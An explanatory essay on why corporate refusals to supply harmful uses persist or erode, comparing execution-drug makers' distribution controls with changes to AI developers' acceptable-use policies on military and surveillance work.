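# What makes corporate refusals to supply harmful uses last or collapse

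## What a refusal to supply is and why it can wear away

A refusal to supply is a company's decision to keep its product or service out of a stated use, even though the law allows the sale. Drug makers have refused to supply the chemicals American prisons use in executions, and technology companies have refused to let their software be used to direct weapons or watch whole populations. Some of these refusals have lasted more than a decade, while others ended within a few years. In a reversal, the company withdraws its refusal, openly or silently. In erosion, the refusal formally stays in place, but exceptions, narrower wording or lax enforcement weaken it.

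A company can withdraw its own refusal to supply whenever it likes, but it cannot lift a legal ban. From outside, the two are easy to confuse. In 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. Hospira opposed the drug's use in executions, but the trade publication Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that the company stopped because it had planned to make the drug in Italy and could not promise the Italian authorities that none of it would be used in executions. Six states got drugs from Dream Pharma, an office above a travel agent in West London, until Britain banned such sales, according to *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior*, by the American civil liberties group ACLU. *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* (Gibson and Lain, 2015) calls European governments "the true change agents" behind the shortage. If this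 is right, much of what looks like corporate conscience was export policy, and anyone judging such a refusal has to ask how much of it would remain without the law.

In a refusal to supply, a seller turns down a buyer, typically for one use only, and leaves the rest of the trade alone. Lundbeck, the Danish maker of the barbiturate pentobarbital, wanted prisons to stop executing people with its drug and wanted patients to go on getting it. A boycott is usually started by buyers against a seller, and it cuts off the whole relationship until something changes.

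Codes about how goods are made cover matters such as pollution, wages or fire exits. Unlike refusals to supply, they deal with the conduct of the company and its suppliers rather than the customer's plans for the product. Many are voluntary codes, which companies adopt without legal duty, alone or as an industry. According to Nash, trade associations tend to write them in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. Voluntary codes are a useful comparison because, like refusals, they are promises that cost money and that no law requires, and because researchers have studied them for much longer.

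Technology companies normally state their refusals in an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with a product. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how AI developers give these policies legal force by writing them into the terms of service or the copyright licence, and how they can then limit or ban the accounts of users who break them.

### Three families of cases

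Most of the execution-drug refusals date from 2011 to 2016. Hospira left the market in early 2011, several states switched to pentobarbital, and Lundbeck restricted sales of that drug in July. Pfizer announced controls on 13 May 2016. Its announcement meant that all 25 makers with federal approval for potential execution drugs had declared their opposition, as Dyer reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (2016).

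Industry codes go back further. The American chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a deadly chemical accident. Oil and mining companies agreed on principles for their security forces in 2000, and a certification scheme for diamonds took effect in 2003. Codes in the clothing industry changed after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013. Within weeks, brands and unions had signed a binding agreement, which is a code written as a contract that another party can enforce before a court or arbitrator.

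The AI cases are the most recent. Google promised in 2018 not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, after an outcry over its work on the Defense Department's Project Maven, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by the privacy organisation EPIC. It removed that promise on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). On 26 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a product for any legal purpose. On 3 March the Secretary of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes its products from government systems and from contractors' work on them. Both dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An appeals court upheld the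 exclusion on 25 September, and Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

### Four questions that people run together

A refusal to supply can work in at least four senses: its text still stands, the company and its customers obey it, the refused customer cannot get the product elsewhere, or there is less of the harm it was meant to prevent.

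Comparing today's policy with an old copy is enough to show whether the text has changed, but finding out whether the company obeys it takes order records, audits or leaks. The White House commitments that 15 AI companies made in 2023 show why the first check can't replace the second. The commitments stayed in place when President Biden's later executive order on AI was rescinded, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) still needed a separate analysis to learn whether the companies were keeping them.

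All four can be applied to execution drugs. The manufacturers have maintained their objections for more than ten years. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether those objections are obeyed, because many states keep their suppliers' names secret, but the Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks executions, reported that states that could no longer buy on the open market turned to alternative and in some cases illegal sources. Some states can clearly still get the drug. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports that Texas and Tennessee both injected prisoners with pentobarbital in the autumn of 2026.

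Execution counts alone cannot show whether the refusals reduced harm, because nobody can observe how many executions there would have been if the drugs had been easy to get. *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) reports that American states executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009 and therefore more than in any year since Lundbeck imposed its controls. But the national total mostly reflects the politics of Florida, where 19 of the 47 died and the governor has signed death warrants at a pace unseen in decades. Florida also carried out 13 of the 23 executions in 2026 up to 18 August, while executions elsewhere declined, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026). The law professor Eric Berger, writing after a 2019 Supreme Court decision that favoured the states, observed that executions had nonetheless "ground to a halt" in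 numerous states, often because of trouble with lethal injection.

(Even "less harm" has two readings here. Boynton (2025), in *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, holds death-penalty abolitionists responsible for worse deaths, because officials short of drugs turned to new methods such as the nitrogen gas that killed Kenneth Smith in January 2024. A refusal might lower the number of executions and make the remaining ones crueller.)

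### Why a cheap promise gets expensive

Companies tend to make these promises when they cost little. The refused market may be tiny or may not exist yet, and public anger gives the promise immediate value. Keeping the promise costs more if the market grows. In 2018, when military demand for AI was much smaller than it later became, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. By 2026, a single Pentagon contract, the one Anthropic lost, was worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The market for execution drugs, by contrast, will remain too small to make any manufacturer rich, since a country that executes 47 people in a year needs only a few dozen doses.

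Attention also fades. The staff who protested move to other jobs and reporters move to other stories, so a reversal that would have been a scandal in the first year may get only a day of bad coverage in the seventh. Managers and owners change too, and the new ones did not choose the promise they inherit. But a new owner can also strengthen a refusal, as Pfizer did when it announced tighter controls in 2016, the year after it acquired several potential execution drugs.

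Competition puts steadier pressure on a refusal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 analysis of strain in AI governance, concludes that AI laboratories' voluntary commitments will tend to erode, because laboratories revise them unilaterally and rivals can undercut those that spend on safety. This argument rests on incentives and doesn't show how quickly commitments will erode. It applies especially strongly to refusals, because a rival can take the customer the company turned away.

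### A cost test

A rough inequality helps to arrange the evidence. It is a sorting device and has no standing as a law of corporate behaviour. A company guided by cost holds to its refusal while

m + r < d(b + s + k)

Here m is the profit forgone on the refused sales, and r is all the other business that the customer withdraws, or gets others to withdraw, in retaliation. Together they are what the company gains by giving way. On the right, d is the chance that anyone notices the company giving way. If someone does, the company loses b in reputation, s in staff who leave or won't join, and k in legal liability. All the amounts have to cover the same period.

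Suppose a drug maker forgoes $0.1 million in profit by refusing to sell to prisons. The prisons cannot retaliate, so r is 0. The company thinks that if it did sell to them, there would be an even chance of discovery (d = 0.5), and it expects discovery to cost it $20 million. The left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the refusal holds. Selling to the prisons would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery fell below half of one percent.

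Suppose a technology supplier would forgo $200 million in profit by refusing, and the customer could retaliate by withdrawing another $500 million of business. If the company supplies the technology, discovery is nearly certain (d = 0.9) and would cost it $600 million. Refusing therefore loses $700 million, while supplying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 600 = $540 million, so the company gives way. More publicity would not change this, since even certain discovery (d = 1) would raise the expected loss to only $600 million. Without retaliation, refusing would lose only $200 million and the company would hold firm. The tipping point comes when retaliation (r) reaches $340 million.

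Retaliation of this kind has already happened. The 2026 designation barred the military's contractors, as well as the military itself, from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A federal judge in California found a parallel designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while the appeals court held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. This disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic, because lost business counts towards r whether or not the customer had a right to withdraw it.

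The inequality's largest omission is the convictions of the people in charge. Some executives would refuse even if it hurt the company, and others would drop a promise that still benefited the company because they never believed in it. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's clause with a large contract at stake. Its leaders may have expected that giving in would do more harm, through lost reputation and staff, than losing the contract, or they may have been willing to refuse regardless. The inequality fits both explanations, which is a weakness, because one can explain nearly any outcome afterwards by adjusting b. Anyone who uses the test should write down the numbers before the outcome is known.

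The inequality also treats the company as one person with one set of accounts, but a sales director may earn a bonus on m this year while a successor bears b. A company can also give way in steps too small for anyone to notice, so that d is low for each step even if it would be high for the whole. The inequality also leaves out the harm itself, and a refusal can last for decades because the customer loses nothing by it.

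### Three kinds of mechanism

In the spring of 2011, Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states, demanding that they stop using pentobarbital in executions. No prison replied, and more states were planning to adopt the drug, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*. Lundbeck had objected without any mechanism to back its objection. A company can back an objection with contractual, distributional or reputational measures, and each kind changes different terms in the inequality.

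Contractual mechanisms raise k less often than one might think. An acceptable-use policy binds the customer but not the company that wrote it. The company can usually publish a new version next month without owing anyone anything, so k stays near zero for a reversal. To raise k, the company has to give another party the right to enforce the promise against it, as the brands did after Rana Plaza. A contract that also gives outsiders a right to inspect raises d.

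Distributional mechanisms control where the product goes. In July 2011 Lundbeck began reviewing orders for pentobarbital before shipment, denying those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions, and requiring buyers to agree in writing not to redistribute the drug, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*. Pfizer (2016) limited seven products to a select group of wholesalers. These are examples of restricted distribution, which means selling only through approved channels to approved buyers who agree not to resell for the refused use. Its first effect is to support obedience by hindering diversion, in which the product reaches the refused use through a distributor, a reseller or a false statement. It also keeps m small, because Lundbeck gave up only the orders it turned down, whereas Hospira,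 which could not control its drug all the way to the end user, gave up the whole product. It probably also raises d a little, because somebody has to change the ordering rules before a prison can buy, and wholesalers will see the change.

Reputational mechanisms raise b and s. Journalists and employees can compare a company's later conduct with its public pledge, and outside inspectors raise d. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when one member misbehaves, which leaves the offender's own b small. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's code, the best-known test of whether reputation is enough by itself. They found that opportunism could overcome even strong institutional pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain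 without explicit sanctions. In King's view, given in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the more effective programmes face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties who check compliance.

None of these mechanisms does much to change r. The customer sets r, and if it can withdraw enough other business, that loss can outweigh considerable reputational concerns.

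## Wording the refusal and deciding who can change it

The company alone decides how to word its refusal, while the customer decides how hard to retaliate and rivals decide whether to take the lost business. The wording mostly affects d, the chance that anyone notices the company giving way. A single invoice to a prison proves that a drug maker broke a promise never to sell to prisons, but outsiders can't tell whether it has broken a promise to sell responsibly.

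### The drafting choices

A refusal can name the use it rules out, or it can state a principle and leave readers to work out what it covers. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. A named use is easier to check, but it may rule out work that nobody objects to. Makers of execution drugs could easily name the use they refused, because an execution is a single act that officials schedule in advance. A refusal of "military" uses is harder to word, because the term covers everything from missiles to payroll.

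A principle can cover uses its drafters did not foresee. OpenAI relied on this argument in January 2024, when it rewrote its usage policy around "universal principles". Its spokesperson Niko Felix defended "Don't harm others" as "broad yet easily grasped" in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). But two honest readers can apply such a principle differently, and the company decides which reading to follow.

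In June 2018, after an outcry over its Project Maven contract, Google published a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It covered weapons and anything else built or used mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. Google's technology analysed drone footage in Project Maven, and one could argue either way about whether such software would "directly facilitate" injury. The wording therefore left unclear whether the list ruled out the project that had prompted it. The list also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but Google did not name the norms. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague on the first day, in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

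A second choice is between a flat ban, which rules out a use whatever its benefits, and a balancing test, which lets the company go ahead if it thinks the benefits are large enough. A flat ban can exclude harmless uses, as when a ban on military uses rules out an army hospital's appointment system. A balancing test avoids this, but the company does the weighing in private and earns money only if it decides to go ahead. The company can also change its answer under a balancing test without changing the text, whereas to escape a flat ban it has to delete it, and somebody may see the deletion. Google's 2018 list contained both kinds. Google could proceed with technologies likely to cause "overall harm" if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but the items on weapons and surveillance had no such exception.

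A company can list the exceptions to a refusal in its policy or grant them at its discretion. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned "any law enforcement application" and then listed what American police could still do: back-office work such as accounting, and the analysis of data to find missing persons. Anyone can check a proposed use against a fixed list, but the company has to reject harmless requests that the drafters overlooked or else rewrite the policy. Discretion avoids this problem, and some government customers prefer to keep their exceptions unpublished, but outsiders then can't tell where the refusal ends.

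None of the AI companies compared below gave its promise an end date, though having one has advantages. Managers can estimate what a promise will cost over five years, and might accept much stricter limits for five years than forever. An end date also forces the company to decide whether to renew on a known day, when reporters can ask about it. On the other hand, letting a promise lapse looks better than breaking it, and the refused customer knows how long to wait. An open-ended promise sounds stronger but may last only until the company next revises its policy.

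Whether a refusal lasts depends a great deal on who can change it, and how. Google's 2018 text had no procedure for changing its list, only "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs a model that others can download, directs users to the "most recent copy" on Meta's website. The licence for a later model, Llama 3.1, likewise requires users to follow a policy kept at a web address that Meta controls. Anthropic reserves the right to update its policy as technology and risks change, and promises to email customers when it does. It published its latest version on 8 October 2026, 35 days before the policy took effect on 12 November, whereas OpenAI gave no notice of its 2024 rewrite.

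Thirty-five days is enough time for someone to object, but the emails go to customers, who need to know what they may do. A customer about to gain a permission has no reason to complain, and the people whom the use might harm don't get the emails. None of these texts gives a vote to anyone outside management.

A stricter rule could require a board vote or the consent of an outside trustee. It could also let new bans apply at once but require the company to publish its reasons and wait ninety days before weakening an existing one. Managers will object that they need to correct mistakes quickly, and that a company afraid of being trapped will promise less. The second objection is a serious one against a trustee's veto, but it is weaker against a waiting period, which delays a correction without blocking it.

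### What four companies changed

| Company | Promise | How long it stood | What followed | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates accepted norms | June 2018 to February 2025 | Three general tenets | Google announced new principles but did not mention the removal |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | From 2023 or earlier to January 2024 | A ban on harming others, with weapons as an example | None beyond a changelog entry |
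| Meta | No military use of Llama | July 2023 to November 2024 for American agencies; the text still stands | An exception outside the policy | Meta announced the exception but did not mention the ban |
| Anthropic | No use for weapons or battlefield management, with no exception for governments | September 2023 to June 2024 | A power to adapt the rules for government customers | Anthropic described the first exceptions publicly |

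In none of the four cases do the texts or announcements show that anyone outside management had to agree.

Google's promise lasted longest, at almost six years and eight months. Google published its replacement in *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about the company's annual report on responsible AI. The post's section on the new principles doesn't mention the old list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, used screenshots to show that Google had removed the promise. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Google (2026) still described the change as an update to reflect its "latest understanding" of opportunities and risks.

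Little in the 2025 announcement is new. Google still weighs whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, as it did in the first item of the 2018 list. The phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" comes word for word from the fourth item. Google also kept a minor factor from 2018, whether it is building something to order or supplying a general-purpose tool. It dropped the second and third items, which named weapons and surveillance, and kept the parts that called for its own judgement.

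In its new principles, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Google promises oversight and due diligence "to align with user goals" as well as with social responsibility and international law. Adding user goals is odd, since a company refuses to supply because it objects to what the user wants to do.

OpenAI gave even less explanation for its deletion. Until 10 January 2024, its policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the changelog, OpenAI called the new version "clearer" and said it offered "more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The Intercept noticed the deletion within two days.

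The new wording on weapons was slightly broader than the old, since it covered using them as well as developing them. But it no longer covered other military work, such as supply, planning, intelligence and procurement. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons development "narrowly defined". Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, pointed to a shift from a clear prohibition towards compliance with the law. This is a large shift, because much of warfare is lawful. However, the old ban may have been weaker in practice than on paper, since OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would enforce it.

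Meta kept the wording of its policy but changed who had to follow it. Since 2023 the policy had prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. One partner was adapting the model for "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities". Clegg did not mention the prohibition. A spokesperson extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, NDTV reported. AIhub (2024) wrote that the decision "appears to contravene" the policy, whereas Deccan Herald called it an exception. "Exception" is probably more accurate, since a product's owner can permit one user to do what it forbids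 others to do.

Meta has never written the exception into its policy. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released in 2025, repeats the military ban and adds references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. Meta chooses which armies may use its model, but someone who read only the policy would conclude that it refuses them all. The ban also seems to have had little technical support. Developers often train their models to avoid output that would break their policies, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* quotes Meta's list of the risks that such training was meant to reduce in Llama 2. The list includes crime, hate and unqualified advice, but not military use.

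Anthropic's written exception is broad. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) allows the company to agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if the contract and its safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The same month, Anthropic described the first such exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of coming military action. Its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's own safety scale, a limit that Anthropic said applied "at present".

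These limits appeared only in the announcement, not in the policy, so Anthropic could drop any of them in its next contract without changing any wording that the public can compare across versions. The clause remains unchanged in the November 2026 version. But discretion can also support a refusal. The clause allowed Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's any-lawful-use terms in February 2026, and Anthropic declined.

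### Anthropic's promise to pause

That same month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the development of more powerful models, whatever competitors did, if safety measures fell behind. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which sets out the safety levels just mentioned and what the company must do at each. A pause restricts what a company builds without turning away any particular customer, so it isn't a refusal to supply, but the same people could amend it in the same way.

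Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would continue and set the pace, and the world might be no safer. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors, and a unilateral promise has value only while others continue. Critics saw Anthropic as joining the race it had warned about. In November 2026, the organisers of a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the removal when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

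The episode also matters for the government exceptions, because Anthropic had tied them to a safety level and can rewrite the document that defines those levels.

### Do the reasons fit the texts?

Companies have good reasons to revise old refusals. Drafters make mistakes, threats change, and a rule that blocks harmless work discredits the whole policy. But these reasons justify a particular revision only if the new text makes the change that the company's stated reason calls for.

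OpenAI said it revised the policy for clarity. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it told Army Technology that the old word "military" left the status of such work unclear. That was a real defect, but OpenAI could have fixed it by adding one line allowing defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it removed the whole military category. When The Intercept asked whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesperson, Felix, declined to say, so the revision left the policy on military use less clear than before.

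Clarity is a better justification for much of what Anthropic did in 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company moved its rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites from several sections into one. The weapons rules also became much more specific, and now cover software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the fitting of weapons to drones. These details are more useful to a customer than a general ban on weapons.

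Google pointed to AI's growth from a niche research topic into something as widespread as mobile phones, and to the frameworks that the G7 countries and standards bodies had meanwhile published. These changes explain why Google might want to add to its 2018 list, but not why it should remove weapons and surveillance from it. If anything, a more widespread technology has more harmful uses to name, and Google did not identify anything in the outside frameworks that replaces its own promise.

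Google also cited a "global competition" in which democracies should lead. If that had been its only reason, the announcement would probably have opened weapons work only to democracies, but it contains no such limit. Meta gave a similar reason and acted more consistently with it, opening Llama only to the United States and four close allies.

Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that China had reworked Llama for military purposes. Meta could have argued that people who download a model can ignore its licence, so the ban may mainly have held back contractors who obey licences. That argument would have been stronger than the one Meta published, but it is a good reason to change the rule, not to keep it and exempt selected customers.

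Competition from rivals is generally a weak reason for dropping a refusal, because nearly every company already has rivals when it makes its promise. A company that would change its mind if competitors began to supply the refused use can write that condition into the refusal. The promise would be weaker, but outsiders could check whether competitors had begun to supply the use.

### Signs of erosion in the wording

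Comparing versions of the policy would have revealed nothing at Meta, but it works well elsewhere if someone has kept the old text. Anthropic links its current policy to the previous one and keeps replaced versions online. In Google's case, reporters had to rely on screenshots, so anyone who depends on a refusal should save a dated copy on the first day.

- The default changes sides. Until at least 2024 Anthropic banned all police use except what it listed. In Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of November 2026, it lists the police uses it bans, such as decisions to investigate or arrest, along with anything that impairs civil liberties. Parts of the new list are stricter than the old text. But a use that nobody thought of used to fall on the forbidden side, and now it falls on the permitted side unless it infringes someone's rights.

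- A qualifier appears at the end of a sentence. In 2024 Anthropic's customers could not use Claude to score people for trustworthiness or social behaviour. In 2026 they may not do so "without notification or their consent". On one reading, a customer may now score anybody it has informed.

- A verb goes missing. The 2023 policy forbade customers to design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons. In June 2024 the line covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them, and use had gone, even though Anthropic's announcement that month still counted "the design or use of weapons" among its restrictions. Here the loss was temporary, since the 2026 text again covers the operation of weapons.

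- The company begins to prepare readers for change. Under a later copy of the 2018 list, in Google's *AI Principles*, stands the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." It was not in the original post. Of all the changes here, it gave the plainest advance warning.

- The company adds a sentence on whom it does not refuse. Anthropic's 2026 rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". Lundbeck, by contrast, turned away prisons as buyers. The sentence may be a mere clarification, because Anthropic's earlier bans also concerned uses. Still, it assures a weapons maker that it can be a customer for other work.

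- A loosening travels under a mild name. In 2024 Anthropic banned the promotion of any candidate or party. The 2026 section on elections is mostly about deception, impersonation and interference with voting. As Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic called the change "refocusing" and described most of the year's revisions as clarifications of existing rules. Words like these are a reason to read the old and new sections line by line.

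## Controlling distribution: execution drugs, cloud services and released models

Most manufacturers never deal with the end users of their products. An American drug maker sells mainly to wholesalers, who supply hospitals and pharmacies. Even a well-worded refusal can fail further down that chain. Marris reported in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* in January 2011 that Oklahoma's prisons got their pentobarbital from a private pharmacist whose name the state kept secret. Prison staff picked it up, apparently for cash and without a receipt.

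The cost test measures what a company gains by giving way. Diversion is a different problem, because the company hasn't given way and may not know the diversion has happened. To prevent it, the company has to learn who its customers' customers are.

### Hospira leaves the market

Hospira regularly told every state that it disapproved of executions with its thiopental, but the states went on using it. The company suspended production in the summer of 2009, when the maker of the active ingredient pulled out, and planned to resume at a plant near Milan. Italy then wanted Hospira to control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to the company's statement of 21 January, reproduced in *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011). After talking to its wholesalers, Hospira concluded that it couldn't prevent diversion to prisons and that the Italian authorities might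 hold it liable.

Lain (2013), in *Death Penalty Drugs*, presents Hospira's exit from thiopental as the company's chosen way of preventing misuse. Hospira's own account is more credible because it is less flattering. The company blamed "issues outside of our control" and regretted leaving its hospital customers without the drug. It also gave up little revenue, since thiopental brought in less than a quarter of one percent of its sales.

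Hospira may have given up more than its critics wanted when it stopped making sodium thiopental. Hands Off Cain's *Excellent decision by Hospira to cease production of sodium thiopental* (2011) records that the Italian campaign group would have settled for a medical-use clause in Hospira's sales contracts and a commitment to keep Italian-made thiopental out of prisons. Hospira could have written the clause quickly, but it had no system for keeping the commitment.

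### How Lundbeck's system worked

Lundbeck at first said it could do nothing about executions with its drug Nembutal, a brand of pentobarbital. A spokeswoman told Marris in January 2011 that the company had learned of the executions from reporters, and that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that". At the time, several distributors sold Nembutal to any customer with the right controlled-substance licences.

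About five months later Lundbeck had a system. It had meanwhile talked at length with the British campaign group Reprieve, and had come under pressure from investors and from doctors who wrote an open letter to *The Lancet*. Lundbeck (2011) described the new arrangement in a press release on 1 July:

1. Lundbeck replaced its several distributors with a single channel, a specialty pharmacy programme that shipped each order directly to the buyer.

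2. The buyer had to sign a form before receiving the drug. It promised that the purchase was for its own use, that it would not redistribute any without Lundbeck's written permission, and that it would not make the drug available for capital punishment.

3. Lundbeck reviewed each order before shipment and turned down prisons in executing states.

Each step closes gaps left by the others. Refusing orders from prisons would not have stopped Oklahoma's pharmacist, who could have ordered as an ordinary pharmacy, but under the new system the pharmacist would have had to sign a form containing a false statement to keep supplying the state. Prisons also often traded drugs with one another. Lain recounts that Kentucky approached more than two dozen states for thiopental before buying some from Georgia, and that Arkansas shared its supply with three other states. Lundbeck's rule let a prison in a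 state without executions order Nembutal, but the prison had to promise on the form not to pass it on.

The system could not affect vials that prisons already held, although drugs expire and a state that wants to keep executing people eventually has to buy more. Lundbeck said that it "can't make guarantees", since it had never sold directly to prisons. The form's effect also depended on Lundbeck's willingness to act on a breach, and later on that of Akorn, which bought the drug.

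Reviewing every order was practical because few patients need Nembutal. Lundbeck kept it on the market mainly for emergency treatment of severe epileptic seizures. In The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, a company spokesman described how hard it was to restrict distribution and still get the drug to those patients in time.

Lundbeck is also a partial exception to Gibson and Lain's thesis that European governments were mainly responsible for the shortage. Marris noted that the ingredient supplier and the manufacturer of Nembutal were in the United States, so no European government could stop a shipment at the border as Italy might have done with Hospira's. No export law forced Lundbeck to act, although it had a Danish head office, Danish critics and European investors.

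### What export controls added

Britain had restricted thiopental exports two months before Hospira left the market. Lawyers for the business secretary, Vince Cable, at first told the High Court that he couldn't stop exports of a drug with legitimate uses. He changed his position after seeing evidence that exporters were sending it only to death rows, according to the BBC's *US lethal injection drug faces UK export restrictions*. His department then told Marris that capital punishment was "the only trade we were doing on this drug", so British exporters lost no medical sales because of the control.

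In April 2011 Britain added pentobarbital, pancuronium bromide and potassium chloride to its export controls on execution drugs, and called on the European Commission to do the same (Dyer 2011, *UK urges rest of Europe to also ban export of “execution drugs”*). The EU agreed. Lain describes the resulting rule as a permit system in which a manufacturer must show that an export is not for executions.

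The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), the version now in force, requires a manufacturer that wants to sell a listed drug to a distributor abroad to tell the authorities what it has done to keep the drug out of executions. A simpler general authorisation is available for some destinations, but a manufacturer that uses a distributor qualifies only if a binding contract obliges the distributor to bind its own customers in turn, preferably with a penalty for breach. European exporters now need legal promises much like those Lundbeck introduced voluntarily. This raises k, the legal cost of giving way, because a company that quietly dropped its controls could lose its permission to export.

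Export law covers only goods that cross the border, but American companies make many of the drugs that American prisons want.

### Missouri and propofol

Makers of thiopental outside the United States also objected to its use in executions. Marris reported that German companies had publicly opposed supplying it for that purpose by January 2011, and Lain writes that a Swiss company asked Nebraska to return a "wrongfully diverted" supply. Missouri, unable to get its old drugs, decided in April 2012 to use propofol, which no state had ever used in an execution. Propofol is a surgical anaesthetic that American medical staff administer about 50 million times a year, according to CHEManager (2013).

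In August 2012, the German company Fresenius Kabi was the only company distributing propofol in the United States. In a letter of 28 August, it told health-care providers that it would stop selling the drug to retail pharmacies and third-party distributors (Zagier, 2012, *Another manufacturer blocks drug for execution use*). It also refused orders from every department of corrections, whether or not the state was executing people. It cut its American distributors to 14 and forbade them to sell to prisons (KRCU, 2013, *Mo. To Return Some Of Potential Execution Drug Supply, But Questions Remain*).

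The new system let a shipment through almost at once. In September 2012, according to KRCU, the Louisiana distributor Morris & Dickson mistakenly shipped propofol to Missouri's Department of Corrections. The shipment was one carton of 20 vials. Salter (2013) reported that on 2 November a Morris & Dickson executive emailed the department's director, blamed a "system failure" and begged for the carton back, writing "Please -- Please -- Please HELP". A salesperson spent a day at the prison in Bonne Terre making the same request, according to Fierce Pharma's *Fresenius punished distributor for selling its drug for executions*.

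Morris & Dickson, a distributor serving more than 600 medical facilities, was desperate because Fresenius Kabi had stopped shipping it propofol. Shipments did not resume until mid-March 2013. A Morris & Dickson employee told The Missouri Times that the suspension had "potentially harmed the public". Fresenius Kabi replied that it had supplied the distributor's customers directly and that there had been no harm.

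Twenty vials is at most one part in 2.5 million of what American medicine uses in a year, assuming every operation uses at least one vial. That error rate is far better than ordinary commercial standards require, but an execution needs so little of a drug that even this rate can be too high.

Missouri kept the carton for 11 months and meanwhile found another seller. A sales representative from Mercer Medical, a supply company, had mentioned propofol while seeking business from prison officials. In June 2013 the state ordered 100 vials from Mercer, which sent 500 by mistake. Hospira had made the vials, some of which came from a batch it later recalled over possible contamination. Hospira told The Missouri Times that Mercer was not an authorised distributor and that it did not know how Mercer had got the drug. It asked Missouri to return the vials and not to use them in an execution.

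By the summer of 2013, propofol had reached Missouri's prisons through two leaks, and two manufacturers had objected in vain. Yet the state never executed anyone with it. Nearly 90 percent of America's propofol came from Europe, and the European Union had said that it might restrict exports if Missouri went ahead. Using Hospira's American-made vials would not have avoided this risk, because EU rules "do not make a distinction on the source of a drug" when officials consider export bans, a Fresenius Kabi spokesman said.

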